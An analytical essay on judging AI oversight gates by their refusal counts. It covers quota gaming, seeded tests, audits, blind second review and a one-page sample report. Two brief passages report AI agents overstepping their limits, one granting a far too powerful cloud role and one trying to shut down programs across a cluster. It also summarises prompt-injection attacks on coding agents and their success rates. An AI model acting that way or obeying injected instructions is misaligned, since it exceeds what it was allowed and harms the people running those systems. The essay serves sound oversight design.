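In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

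The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

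The public facts don't show who is right. The researchers may have shared something they should not have, and OpenAI may also have been stricter with them than with people whose work was less inconvenient.

In their letter, the three also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could happen even if the dismissals were fair, because it depends on what the remaining staff believe. An employee who thinks Korbak lost his job for talking to an evaluator will be more careful about what she tells evaluators.

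If so, OpenAI's later counts of objections would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company's staff notice the same faults every year. In the year before a dismissal, they report 10 serious faults and 20 minor ones, and the company fixes four of the serious ones and 18 of the minor ones. Afterwards, they still report the 20 minor faults but only two serious ones, because reporting serious faults could anger a manager. The company fixes one of the two serious faults and again fixes 18 minor ones.

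The company has fixed three fewer serious faults than the year before, and its managers haven't heard about eight that they would have known about then. Yet the drop in objections from 30 to 22 could make the product look safer, and the rise in the share fixed from 73% to 86% makes the company seem more responsive.

Publicity about the dismissals might instead encourage other employees to speak up, or to take their concerns to journalists and regulators rather than their managers. Neither a rise nor a fall in objections at OpenAI after October would therefore prove whether its staff feel safe to object.

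Comparing the staff's objections with an outside team's findings would help show whether employees are keeping quiet. They may be if outsiders keep finding serious faults that employees could easily have noticed but never reported. The comparison fails when the outsiders depend on employees to tell them where to look, because both groups would then miss the same faults. A capture–recapture estimate, which uses the overlap between the two groups' findings to estimate the total number of faults, would also leave those faults out.

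## What happens when refusals become a target?

A company that suspects its staff have stopped objecting could ask them for more objections. It might tell its release board to refuse at least 10% of proposals, or pay a red team for each fault it reports. The number of objections would almost certainly rise, because the people who have to meet the target also decide how often to object, but they might not be any better at finding faults.

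### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists know this problem from monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks set targets for measures of the money supply that had seemed to predict other things about the economy. The economist Charles Goodhart was struck that these relationships seemed to break down most for the measures banks had chosen as targets, although some could have been expected to weaken anyway after the oil shock and interest rate swings of 1973–74. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he says he meant this as a humorous, throwaway line.

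People now use Goodhart's law more broadly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to cases where people use a metric to improve a system and push the metric so far that raising it further is useless or harmful.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, says that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was American police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some delayed recording complaints until they had solved the crimes, which spoiled the statistics. The target also changed who got punished and for what, because some burglars got lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to, probably including some they hadn't committed.

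A refusal target could damage both the measure and the review itself. The rejection rate would mostly reflect the target, and reviewers would spend time producing refusals that they could have spent reading.

### How to refuse more without reviewing better

A reviewer who needs more refusals to meet a target can refuse submissions at random and find reasons afterwards. She can also refuse over trivial faults that are real but unrelated to risk, such as a missing signature or a typo in a safety report. If conditional approvals count towards the target, she can approve a model on condition that the developers "continue to monitor" it, which they were going to do anyway.

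Splitting one refusal into several is harder to spot. Suppose a board receives ten proposals, approves nine and finds three faults in the tenth. It could list all three faults in one refusal, for a rejection rate of 10%. Or it could mention one fault, wait for the team to fix it and resubmit, and then mention the next. If the team gives up after the third refusal, the board has refused three of 12 submissions, or 25%.

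Applicants can also inflate the number of refusals. A team that wants one model approved can submit it alongside two versions it never intended to launch. The board can reject the extra versions, and the model the team wants may look cautious by comparison. Similarly, managers who have already decided to drop a model, for example because it costs too much to run, can ask the safety board to veto it first and then announce the veto.

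### Three routes to the same 10%

These methods have very different effects on how many bad submissions get through. To compare them, we need to measure how well a reviewer tells good submissions from bad ones. Signal detection theory does this with a number called d′ ("d-prime").

Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each submission is. Bad submissions look more suspicious on average, but some look harmless, and some acceptable ones look alarming. If the impressions for both kinds follow bell curves with the same spread, d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, she can't tell the two kinds apart. At a d′ of 1, a randomly chosen bad submission will look more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one about 76% of the time, and at a d′ of 3, about 98% of the time.

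A d′ of 1 is weak but realistic. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they also refused 3% of the harmless ones, their d′ was about 0.8.

A hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 1 receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 are bad. She refuses only the 116 (1.2%) that look very suspicious. These include 18 of the 200 bad submissions, a hit rate of 9%. Her manager then tells her to refuse 10% of submissions. The table compares three ways she could meet that target.

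| | Genuine bad submissions refused (of 200) | Acceptable submissions refused (of 9,800) | Reported rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the target** | 18 (9%) | 98 | 1.2% |
| **She lowers her threshold** | 75 (38%) | 925 | 10% |
| **She adds random refusals** | 34 (17%) | 966 | 10% |
| **Colleagues add 982 proposals designed to fail** | 18 (9%) | 98 | 10% |

If she lowers her threshold and refuses anything that looks moderately suspicious, she catches 57 more bad submissions, but about 92% of her refusals are now mistakes. If she keeps her old threshold and refuses some of the rest at random, she catches only 16 more and makes slightly more mistakes. In the last row, she refuses all 982 hopeless proposals and judges the genuine ones as before, so just as many bad submissions get through.

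A careless auditor might even prefer the worst of the three. If the auditor counted the hopeless proposals as ordinary bad submissions, the reviewer would seem to have caught 1,000 of 1,182 bad ones, or 85%, and about 91% of her refusals would look justified. An auditor who samples refusals therefore has to check whether anyone wanted the proposal to pass, as well as whether the refusal was justified.

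### Patents: checking approvals but not refusals

The US patent office shows what can happen when an organisation puts pressure on one kind of decision. In 2004, the office's checkers found errors in 5.3% of the patent applications that examiners had approved. The office already reviewed approvals in one field a second time, and in May 2005 it extended this "second pair of eyes" to every field, as Inventors Digest reports. An examiner who approved an application could now expect a colleague to check it for mistakes.

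According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's presentation *Quality updates and initiatives* (2009), the error rate among approvals fell to 3.1% by 2009. But the share of completed applications that examiners approved, which had been 70.9% in 2000, also fell from 62.5% to 40.6%.

In 2009, the new director of the US patent office, David Kappos, told examiners that "patent quality does not equal rejection", even though the office had not announced a quota for rejections. His email, quoted in Patently-O's *Director Kappos* (2009), mentions speculation that the office was encouraging examiners to reject applications because people took a low approval rate as a sign of quality.

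As a rough estimate from these figures, examiners wrongly approved about 33 of every 1,000 completed applications in 2004 and 13 in 2009, by the checkers' standard. They correctly approved about 592 in 2004 and 393 in 2009. If the applications were equally good in both years, the office avoided about 20 bad approvals per 1,000 applications and lost about 200 good ones.

Many of those 200 were probably delayed rather than lost. An applicant who fails can pay a fee to have the office continue the examination, and these repeat requests rose from 13.0% of filings in 2004 to 29.9% in 2009. IPWatchdog (2010), a patent law blog, argues that examiners had a reason to cause these requests. Examiners worked to a production quota measured in points, which rewarded splitting because they could earn more points by refusing an application the first time and making the applicant come back. But IPWatchdog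 notes that repeat requests had been available since 2000 and the steep fall in approvals began only in 2002, so repeat requests can't be the whole explanation.

Some evidence suggests that the rejections did not get worse. Applicants can appeal to a board, which upheld at least part of the examiner's decision in 62% of cases in 2006 and 73% in 2009. However, the board sees only rejections that the applicant appealed and the office chose to defend. The office reopened or approved about 41% of the applications appealed in 2009 without waiting for the board. The error rate among all rejections could be much higher or lower than in the cases the board decided.

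### More inspections in India

The patent figures can't separate the effect of the extra checks from other changes in those years. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an environmental regulator in India. The regulator doubled the number of inspections for one group of industrial plants, but it had to choose the plants for the extra visits at random.

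The plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more than before. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose. When the regulator was free to choose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten inspections. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

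The regulator carried out the extra inspections as agreed, without gaming the count, but they achieved little. The study found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so it was not an especially good judge, but its judgement was still much better than chance. The same was true in the worked example, where the weak reviewer caught 57 more bad submissions when she used her judgement, compared with 16 more when she refused at random. When people fill a quota by picking cases at random, they don't use what they know about where to look.

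### Can a company appoint someone to disagree?

A company could make objecting one person's job instead of demanding refusals from everyone. The Catholic Church did this from 1587 to 1983 with the devil's advocate, an official who argued against each candidate for sainthood. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent.

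In one experiment, groups of four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low sum. The researchers had written the messages that each person saw from the other three. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high sum, either as her real opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were identical in both cases. People who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

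The other experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether the advocate's real beliefs mattered. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed scripted objections. She played either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with what she argued, or one known to agree with it. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could.

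Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference. Even the one who believed everything she said lost the benefit of sincere dissent because she had been asked to say it. Nemeth suggests that a person playing a role shows no courage, and that others engage with her differently because they can't persuade her to change her mind.

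If a board has to refuse 10% of proposals, colleagues can't tell whether a member who votes no has seen a danger or is helping to fill the quota. They may then take every refusal less seriously, including those she would have made without the quota.

Other researchers view assigned dissent more favorably. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found devil's advocacy improved group performance compared with relying on experts without any conflict. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) report an experiment in which groups of middle managers using a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but their members accepted the decisions less readily.

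The two sets of results mostly concern different questions. Schwenk's research compares a devil's advocate with no opposition, while Nemeth's main comparison is with a person who really disagrees. An assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. The experiments also measured different things, and producing more ideas about a management problem is not the same as choosing the right strategy or noticing that a model is dangerous.

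Effort may matter as well as sincerity. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm that, after choosing a stock, has someone spend several days writing a case against buying it and then answer questions about it. She considers this close to real dissent. A board that has to meet a quota of objections by a deadline is unlikely to get that kind of work.

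Sincere dissenters can be useful even when they are wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave groups a problem they could solve only by combining facts that different members held. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong answer hardly ever solved it. Groups that began with different answers solved it significantly more often, even if all those answers were wrong, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. So an objection that loses the vote can still improve the decision, but it would not appear in a count of refusals.

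None of this means red teams have to believe in their objections. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins finds little general evidence that red teams improve group decisions, but he means teams that argue against a plan. Apollo's attacks on Claude Code's classifier didn't depend on persuading anyone. An attack that gets past a classifier exposes a fault whether or not the attacker was paid to find it. Assigned dissent should therefore be more reliable when the objector can demonstrate the problem than when others have only her word that a risk is too high.

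### Directors who rarely say no

Independent directors of Chinese listed companies are not required to dissent, but their dissent is public. These directors come from outside the company and are supposed to protect ordinary shareholders. Since 2004, companies have had to disclose how they vote, including who dissented and why. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), collected every case from 2004 to 2012 in which at least one independent director abstained or voted against a proposal.

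Jiang and colleagues found 859 proposals that drew dissent from an independent director, at 609 board meetings, or about 0.6% of all meetings. Of those proposals, 92% still passed. The survey figures they used to estimate the number of meetings imply that the boards blocked roughly one proposal in 5,000 after such a dissent. By rejection rate alone, the boards look about as ceremonial as the surveillance court.

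Investors, banks and the government nevertheless took dissent seriously. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement. New bank lending to the companies fell compared with similar companies, and dissent almost always led the stock market regulator to investigate. Dissent was also more likely at companies that related businesses owed large sums. Controlling shareholders can use such debts to take money out of a company.

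Dissent is informative here partly because directors who dissent risk losing their seats. At these companies, 44.6% of directors who dissented were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of those who didn't. First-term directors, who could still hope for a second term, were less likely to dissent than second-term directors voting on the same proposal. A director who risks her seat probably has a reason, as does an AI developer that gives up a valuable launch.

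Researchers disagree about whether directors benefit from dissenting. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more seats on other boards and were less likely to be punished for a company's wrongdoing. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (2018) found that directors who formally objected tended to lose directorships. If the second result is right, many directors who see a problem probably stay silent, and the 0.6% figure understates how often they had doubts.

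The fall in share prices also doesn't prove that dissenters were right about a particular proposal, since investors may have been reacting to news that the board was quarrelling. But investors would have little reason to react if the regulator required every director to vote no on 5% of proposals. Most of those votes would concern matters the director didn't care about, and investors couldn't easily tell which ones she did care about.

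### When a push to refuse would help

There is a reasonable argument for putting some pressure on reviewers. A reviewer may approve a proposal she knows is bad because she wants to avoid a quarrel. If refusing is worse for her than for the organisation, she will refuse too rarely, and a target could give her an excuse to refuse when she already thinks she should.

Whether a refusal target improves oversight depends heavily on how well the reviewer can tell good submissions from bad, which d′ measures. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 1.2% of 10,000 submissions, and a manager asks both to raise this to 2.5%. If both do so by lowering their thresholds for refusal, the one with a d′ of 1 will wrongly refuse about nine more acceptable submissions for each additional bad one she catches. The one with a d′ of 3 will wrongly refuse fewer than two, and the share of bad submissions she catches will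 rise from 52% to 75%, because she had been letting through many that she could see were bad.

The size of the target also matters. As the weaker reviewer lowers her threshold to raise her refusal rate from 1.2% towards 10%, she refuses submissions that look less and less suspicious. At first she wrongly refuses about eight submissions for each additional bad one she catches, but by the end she wrongly refuses about 22. That could still be worthwhile if a bad submission might kill someone and a wrong refusal wastes an afternoon, but it would be foolish if both did about the same harm.

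So a target could help when reviewers are skilled but timid, when missed dangers are much worse than delays, and when the target is modest. A manager who knew these conditions held would already have measured the reviewers' skill, and could reward them for accuracy instead. The patent office does something like this with examiners who want a promotion that lets them approve patents on their own. Patent Progress (2018), an advocacy website, describes a study by Blatt and Huang of the nearly two-year programme these examiners go through. Checkers review a large share of the examiners' decisions, and examiners get the promotion only if their error rate is low enough.

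Patent Progress reports that approvals fell from about 32.5% of examiners' decisions to about 27.5% during the programme, then recovered once it ended. The site treats the fall as proof of better examination, but the approval rate alone can't prove that, because nervous examiners might also reject sound applications. Still, an examiner in this programme has less to gain from a careless refusal than one with a quota, provided the checkers also count wrong refusals as errors.

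A refusal target is also the wrong remedy if reviewers approve too much because they are rushed. Patent examiners who get less time for each application search less for earlier inventions and are less likely to reject an application as obvious. If they had to reject more applications in the same time, they would probably do so over trivial faults.

### Making the count harder to game

The simplest safeguard is to publish refusals without setting a target for them. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the election results, although elections had far more protection against fraud. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently politicians had hardly used the census. Publication does not remove all pressure, since a company may worry about how a low number looks. But no one told the Chinese directors how often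 to dissent, and their votes remained informative for years after disclosure became compulsory.

Auditing refusals as carefully as approvals would remove the advantage American patent examiners had in saying no. It would expose random and trivial refusals, because an auditor could ask what harm each refusal prevented. It would also catch the splitting of one proposal into several submissions, if the auditor tracked the proposal through all of them and counted it once. The auditor should not answer to the people who benefit from the count. When an American school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' test scores, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to the test.

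The remaining tricks are easier to detect if the organisation records how much each refusal disrupted its plans. Refusing a proposal designed to fail, or a product that managers have already abandoned, disrupts almost nothing. A condition that the team would have met anyway adds no work. The organisation should estimate the disruption from documents written before the review, such as launch schedules and budgets, because afterwards the applicant, and possibly the board, has a reason to exaggerate it. If a vetoed model had no launch date, no customers waiting and no staff assigned to it, the board probably didn't stop anything.

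## How can a gate be tested directly, and what should be published?

American airports show the difference between counting refusals and testing a gate, because both happened there in 2015. Security officers found 2,653 guns in carry-on bags that year, 20% more than the year before (Lowy, 2016, *Record number of guns seized at U.S. airports in 2015*). *TSA Found Record Number of Firearms in Carry-on Bags in 2015*, from Security Magazine, counts more than 1.6 billion carry-on bags, or about one gun per 600,000 bags.

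In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) describes one attempt in which an officer patted down the investigator after a metal detector went off, but missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

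The figure of 67 comes from officials who had heard the results of an investigation by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security. The government classified the results, so it has not confirmed the number. But the Inspector General told Congress that November that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, also said the testers were auditors without special training. That matters because the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had described the agency's own red team in 2013 as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit.

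Three catches in 70 attempts is a hit rate of 4%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Nobody could have worked out the hit rate from the number of guns found. The 2015 count of 2,653 is compatible with officers catching nine guns in ten, which would mean about 300 got past them, or only three in 70, which would mean about 59,000 did. The figure of 59,000 is probably far too high, because the investigators were hiding things and many passengers had presumably just forgotten what was in their bags. TSA (2024) announced that the count rose to 6,737 in 2023, which could equally be due to more guns, more passengers or better screening.

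### Fake threats on real bags

The undercover investigators were running a seeded test, in which someone secretly places a known bad item among real ones to see whether the reviewer refuses it. Many airports do this routinely with software called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices, and gives her feedback. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

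*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats. Some of the fakes may have been easy to recognise. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images where the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it had put the threat in a bag.

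A screener who has learned to spot such flaws will score better on the test than she would against a real bomb. But this can't explain most of the gap between 88% and 4%, because even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must also have caught about 82% of the realistic ones.

The two tests were done in different places, and image projection tests one person looking at one screen, while the American investigators tested the whole checkpoint. Roth reported failures of equipment and procedure as well as human error, and said his team had found some layers of security "simply missing". A checkpoint can therefore let through a bomb carried on someone's back even if its screener is excellent at reading X-rays.

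### Designing a seeded test for an AI gate

A seeded test is usually the strongest direct test of a gate because the people running it know the right answer in advance. If the gate is a reviewer approving an AI agent's actions, they can change the words on the approval screen without changing the action itself, as Anthropic did in its trial with 1,053 testers. This is harmless, but it only tests whether the reviewer reads and understands the screen.

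To test the rest of the gate, the tester can submit a dangerous request through the agent's normal route. If the reviewer approves it, the request runs in a disposable copy of the project with fake passwords. This shows whether the request reaches a reviewer and whether a refusal stops it. The coffee-ordering agent's gate would have failed this test because nobody had connected the gate to the quality scores.

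The best test items come from what agents have actually tried to do. Anthropic describes one case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. In another, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster. The billing request is probably the harder test, because it looks routine and the reviewer has to notice that the role is too powerful. Testers should include both obvious and subtle items and report the results for each separately. Otherwise they could produce almost any hit rate by changing the mix.

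Each test item should also fit the work in progress, because a command that deletes a customer database will stand out in a session about the colour of a button. Two experts who don't answer to the team being tested should agree beforehand that each item ought to be refused.

The tester should also plant harmless requests that look similar, such as the billing request with the correct read-only role. Without them, a reviewer who refused everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. Reviewers will probably refuse these requests more often than ordinary harmless ones because they are harder to judge, so an audit of real refusals gives a better estimate of the everyday false-alarm rate.

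Reviewers should know that the organisation plants test items, but not when, so the items need to arrive at ordinary times and in the usual format. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked nine screeners whether they had ever recognised a fake image by a noise or a short delay, and all nine said no. After a trial run, the organisation could ask the people who review an agent's actions the same question about the test items.

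If the reviewer refuses a planted item, the software should remove it and show her the original request, so that the test doesn't hold up her work. It should also leave planted items out of the rejection rate. If she refuses 300 of 10,000 real requests and 80 of 100 planted ones, counting the planted ones would raise her apparent rejection rate from 3% to 3.8%.

### How many test items are enough?

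The number of items depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of error E at the usual 95% confidence level, the number needed is about

n = 1.96² × h(1 − h) / E²

The tester needs about 61 dangerous items to estimate a hit rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. She needs about 96 if the hit rate is near 50%, where the outcome of each item is least predictable. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many items.

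Exposing a very bad gate takes far fewer tests. If reviewers catch 80% of dangerous commands, as their company claims, the chance that they miss the first five is about one in 3,000, so five straight misses would be strong evidence against the claim.

These numbers apply to whatever group the tester wants to describe. If 61 developers each get one item, the tester can estimate the team's average but learns almost nothing about any one developer. To measure one developer to within 10 points, the tester has to give that developer all 61 items.

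Planting many test commands in one afternoon would change the behavior being measured, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which a burst of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, led people to expect more targets afterwards and report them more readily. A reviewer who has just met ten planted commands in an hour will be more suspicious than on a normal day, so the test will overstate her usual hit rate.

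Two experiments on breast screening show how large this effect can be. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked volunteers to search images for a target that appeared in 4% of them, then added enough images with known targets to raise the share to 44%. In the first experiment, the average time volunteers took to decide that an image had no target rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. In the second, which used more realistic images, they caught more real targets than people working under Australia's usual system of two readers, but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images with a target from images without one was about the same.

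An airport may want this extra alertness, since it uses fake threats partly to keep screeners attentive. But an organisation that wants to know how its reviewers normally perform should plant few items and withhold feedback until the test is over. It can check whether it has planted too many by giving some teams five times as many as others. If the teams given more have much higher hit rates, the planting is making them more alert.

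Seeding suits people who approve agents' actions because they make many decisions. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day could see one planted command a day, or 0.5% of the total, and reach 61 in about three months. A team of 30 would reach 61 in just over two days. An automated classifier that judges each action separately isn't affected by how many items are planted, so a company can test it with thousands at once.

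### Audits of approvals and refusals

A seeded test's main weakness is that it contains only the dangers its designer thought of. An expert audit uses real submissions instead. The auditor takes separate random samples of approvals and refusals and judges each case again without seeing the original decision, with more time and, ideally, more information. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses this way.

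Sampling both outcomes is important because reviewers may treat them differently. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. An auditor who looked only at the people hired would see careful review every time.

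Auditing approvals is difficult because mistakes can be very rare. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 agent actions were dangerous. Reviewer A catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly approves 10, while Reviewer B catches 14% and wrongly approves 86. Each reviewer approves 9,700 actions in total. In a random sample of 200 approvals from each, an auditor would expect to find 0.2 mistakes by A and 1.8 by B, and would have about a one in six chance of finding none by B. In a sample of 1,000, the expected numbers are about one and nine, which is usually enough to tell A from B.

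Checking 1,000 approvals at five minutes each takes more than 80 hours of an expert's time. The auditor can reduce this by checking a larger share of the approvals that could do serious harm and adjusting the totals afterwards. She can also be wrong, particularly about product releases, where experts may disagree on how much risk is acceptable.

### A second reviewer who can't see the first answer

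In blind second review, another reviewer decides on the same submission without knowing what the first one decided. Chen and Howe describe this system at Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. The second reviewer needn't be more expert than the first, so this is easier to organise than an audit, but it doubles the work.

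The share of decisions on which two reviewers agree is a poor measure when refusals are rare. Two people who each refuse 3% of requests at random will agree on about 94% of them, because both approve nearly everything. Counting the requests that both refuse works better. If each refuses 300 of 10,000 at random, they will have about nine refusals in common. Two reviewers like A who make mistakes independently will have about 85.

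Even a large overlap doesn't prove that the reviewers are right. Chen and Howe cite earlier research showing that when one person misses a rare target, a second tends to miss it too. Blind review is therefore good at exposing a reviewer who isn't reading, but weaker than an audit or a seeded test at finding faults that everyone misses.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the gate

Ideally, an organisation would compare how much harm happens with and without the gate. It could introduce the gate to teams at different times, in random order, or let a random share of low-risk actions through without review.

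This requires very large samples when the harm is rare. Suppose serious harm occurs in six of every 10,000 sessions without review, and the gate halves that rate. The organisation would need about 78,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to leave one group unprotected, which is hard to defend if the harm is serious.

The comparison is much easier if the tester supplies the attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with text containing hidden malicious instructions, in 72 scenarios tried ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when an automated reviewer checked its actions, so review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without review and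 none succeeded with it.

The Anthropic models resisted almost every attack without the gate, so their perfect record with it is very little evidence about the gate itself. The test also covers only one kind of danger, and repeating 72 scenarios ten times is weaker evidence than 720 different scenarios would be. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, which could change the results.

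### Weaker signs in ordinary records

Most organisations already have records that can suggest a problem, even if they can't be used to measure a hit rate. The most obvious is the time a reviewer spends on each decision, which can prove that she did not read the request. Cigna's doctors, for example, averaged 1.2 seconds per claim. An organisation should look at the spread of times as well as the average, and count the approvals that came faster than anyone could read the request.

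A longer review time is weak evidence of care, because the reviewer may have left the request open while doing something else. She may also be slow without being any better at telling good from bad, like Chen and Howe's volunteers. A minimum time is unlikely to help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including one that forced them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also increased false alarms.

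A more informative test is whether reviewers examine requests more carefully when the stakes are higher. A reviewer who takes three seconds to approve either a command that lists files or one that deletes a database is probably not distinguishing between them. If she takes 40 seconds over the second, she has at least noticed that it is different. The organisation should compare requests of similar length, since longer ones take more time to read regardless of the danger. The reviewer may also be responding to a red warning label rather than to the command itself.

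Differences between reviewers can also point to a problem if the organisation assigns requests at random. Suppose a team refuses 3% of requests on average and one member has refused none of her last 100. A typical member would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so it would be unremarkable in a team of 20. The chance of refusing none of 300 requests is about one in 10,000, and if that happens the organisation should find out what she is doing differently.

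She could still be the best reviewer on the team. It also isn't reassuring if everyone has a similar record. Roth's results were consistent across all eight airports because the checkpoints were failing everywhere.

### Decisions too rare for hidden tests

A board that approves a dozen AI models a year makes too few decisions for a seeded test. If one submission in 12 were fake, the board would take 61 years to review 61 fakes. A convincing fake would also need months of invented test results, and board members would probably hear from colleagues that no such model existed.

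The board can instead practise on cases it knows are exercises. Someone outside the board takes the file from an old release and plants faults, such as a dangerous test result in an appendix or a conclusion that the data don't support. Each member writes down a decision and the reasons for it before discussing the case with the others. Three files with 20 faults in total give a rough estimate of the share of faults that members catch, although a member who skips the appendices will miss every fault there. At least one file should be sound, to test whether the board refuses it anyway.

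The exercise can then continue past the decision. Board members could try to stop an imaginary launch due in an hour, which would show whether they know whom to call and whether that person accepts their authority. Airport screening suggests that such exercises are worth repeating. Roth's office tested checked-baggage screening in 2009 and again in 2014, and found no improvement although the TSA had spent more than $550 million in between.

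A rehearsal can't show whether the board would stop a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because refusing an imaginary launch loses no money. To find out, the organisation needs a record of real decisions. Reviewers should file a dated recommendation before management decides, and the record should show the recommendation and the final decision, with management's reasons if the two differ. At OpenAI, such a record would show how often leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

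Reviewers who expect to be overruled may start recommending whatever management wants. The record should therefore include the concerns they raised while the file was still in draft, just as the surveillance court's later statistics include abandoned applications.

### A short report with invented figures

An organisation can put these results on one page. The table shows how two gates at an imaginary company might report.

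| | Agent actions, one quarter | Model releases, one year |
|---|---|---|
| **Went ahead without review** | 380,000 | 1, for staff use only |
| **Submitted for review** | 20,000 | 12 |
| **Withdrawn before a decision** | 400 | 2 |
| **Changed before a decision because of reviewers' comments** | 900 | 5 |
| **Refused, after any reversals** | 600 (3%) | 1 (8%) |
| **Approved with conditions** | 250 | 4 |
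| **Conditions met when checked** | 240 of 250 | 7 of 9 |
| **Refusals reversed by management** | 12 of 612 | 1 of 2 |
| **Planted dangers caught** | 62 of 100 | 13 of 20, in rehearsals |
| **Harmless look-alikes refused** | 14 of 200 | 0 of 1 |
| **Wrong approvals found by audit** | 4 of 1,000 | 1 of 9 |
| **Wrong refusals found by audit** | 150 of 200 | 0 of 1 |

The company can check the seeded test against its audit of agent actions. Reviewers approved 19,000 actions, and if 0.4% of those approvals were wrong, they let through about 76 dangerous actions. A quarter of their 600 refusals were right, so they stopped about 150. They therefore caught about 66% of dangerous actions, close to the 62% they caught in the seeded test. The audit found only four wrong approvals, so its estimate is rough, and the true rate could be from about 43% to 88%. But if the audit had given 30% and the seeded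 test 90%, the company would have had reason to suspect that its planted items were too easy.

The audit also puts the everyday false-alarm rate at about 2.3%, compared with 7% for the look-alikes. The company can use a hit rate and a false-alarm rate to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to later rejection rates and estimate whether dangerous requests are becoming more common.

The reversal is probably the most important entry for the release board. Reviewers refused two models, but management released one of them anyway, and outsiders could not have known this from the single refusal that stood. The two unmet conditions also matter, because approval with conditions that nobody enforces is close to unconditional approval.

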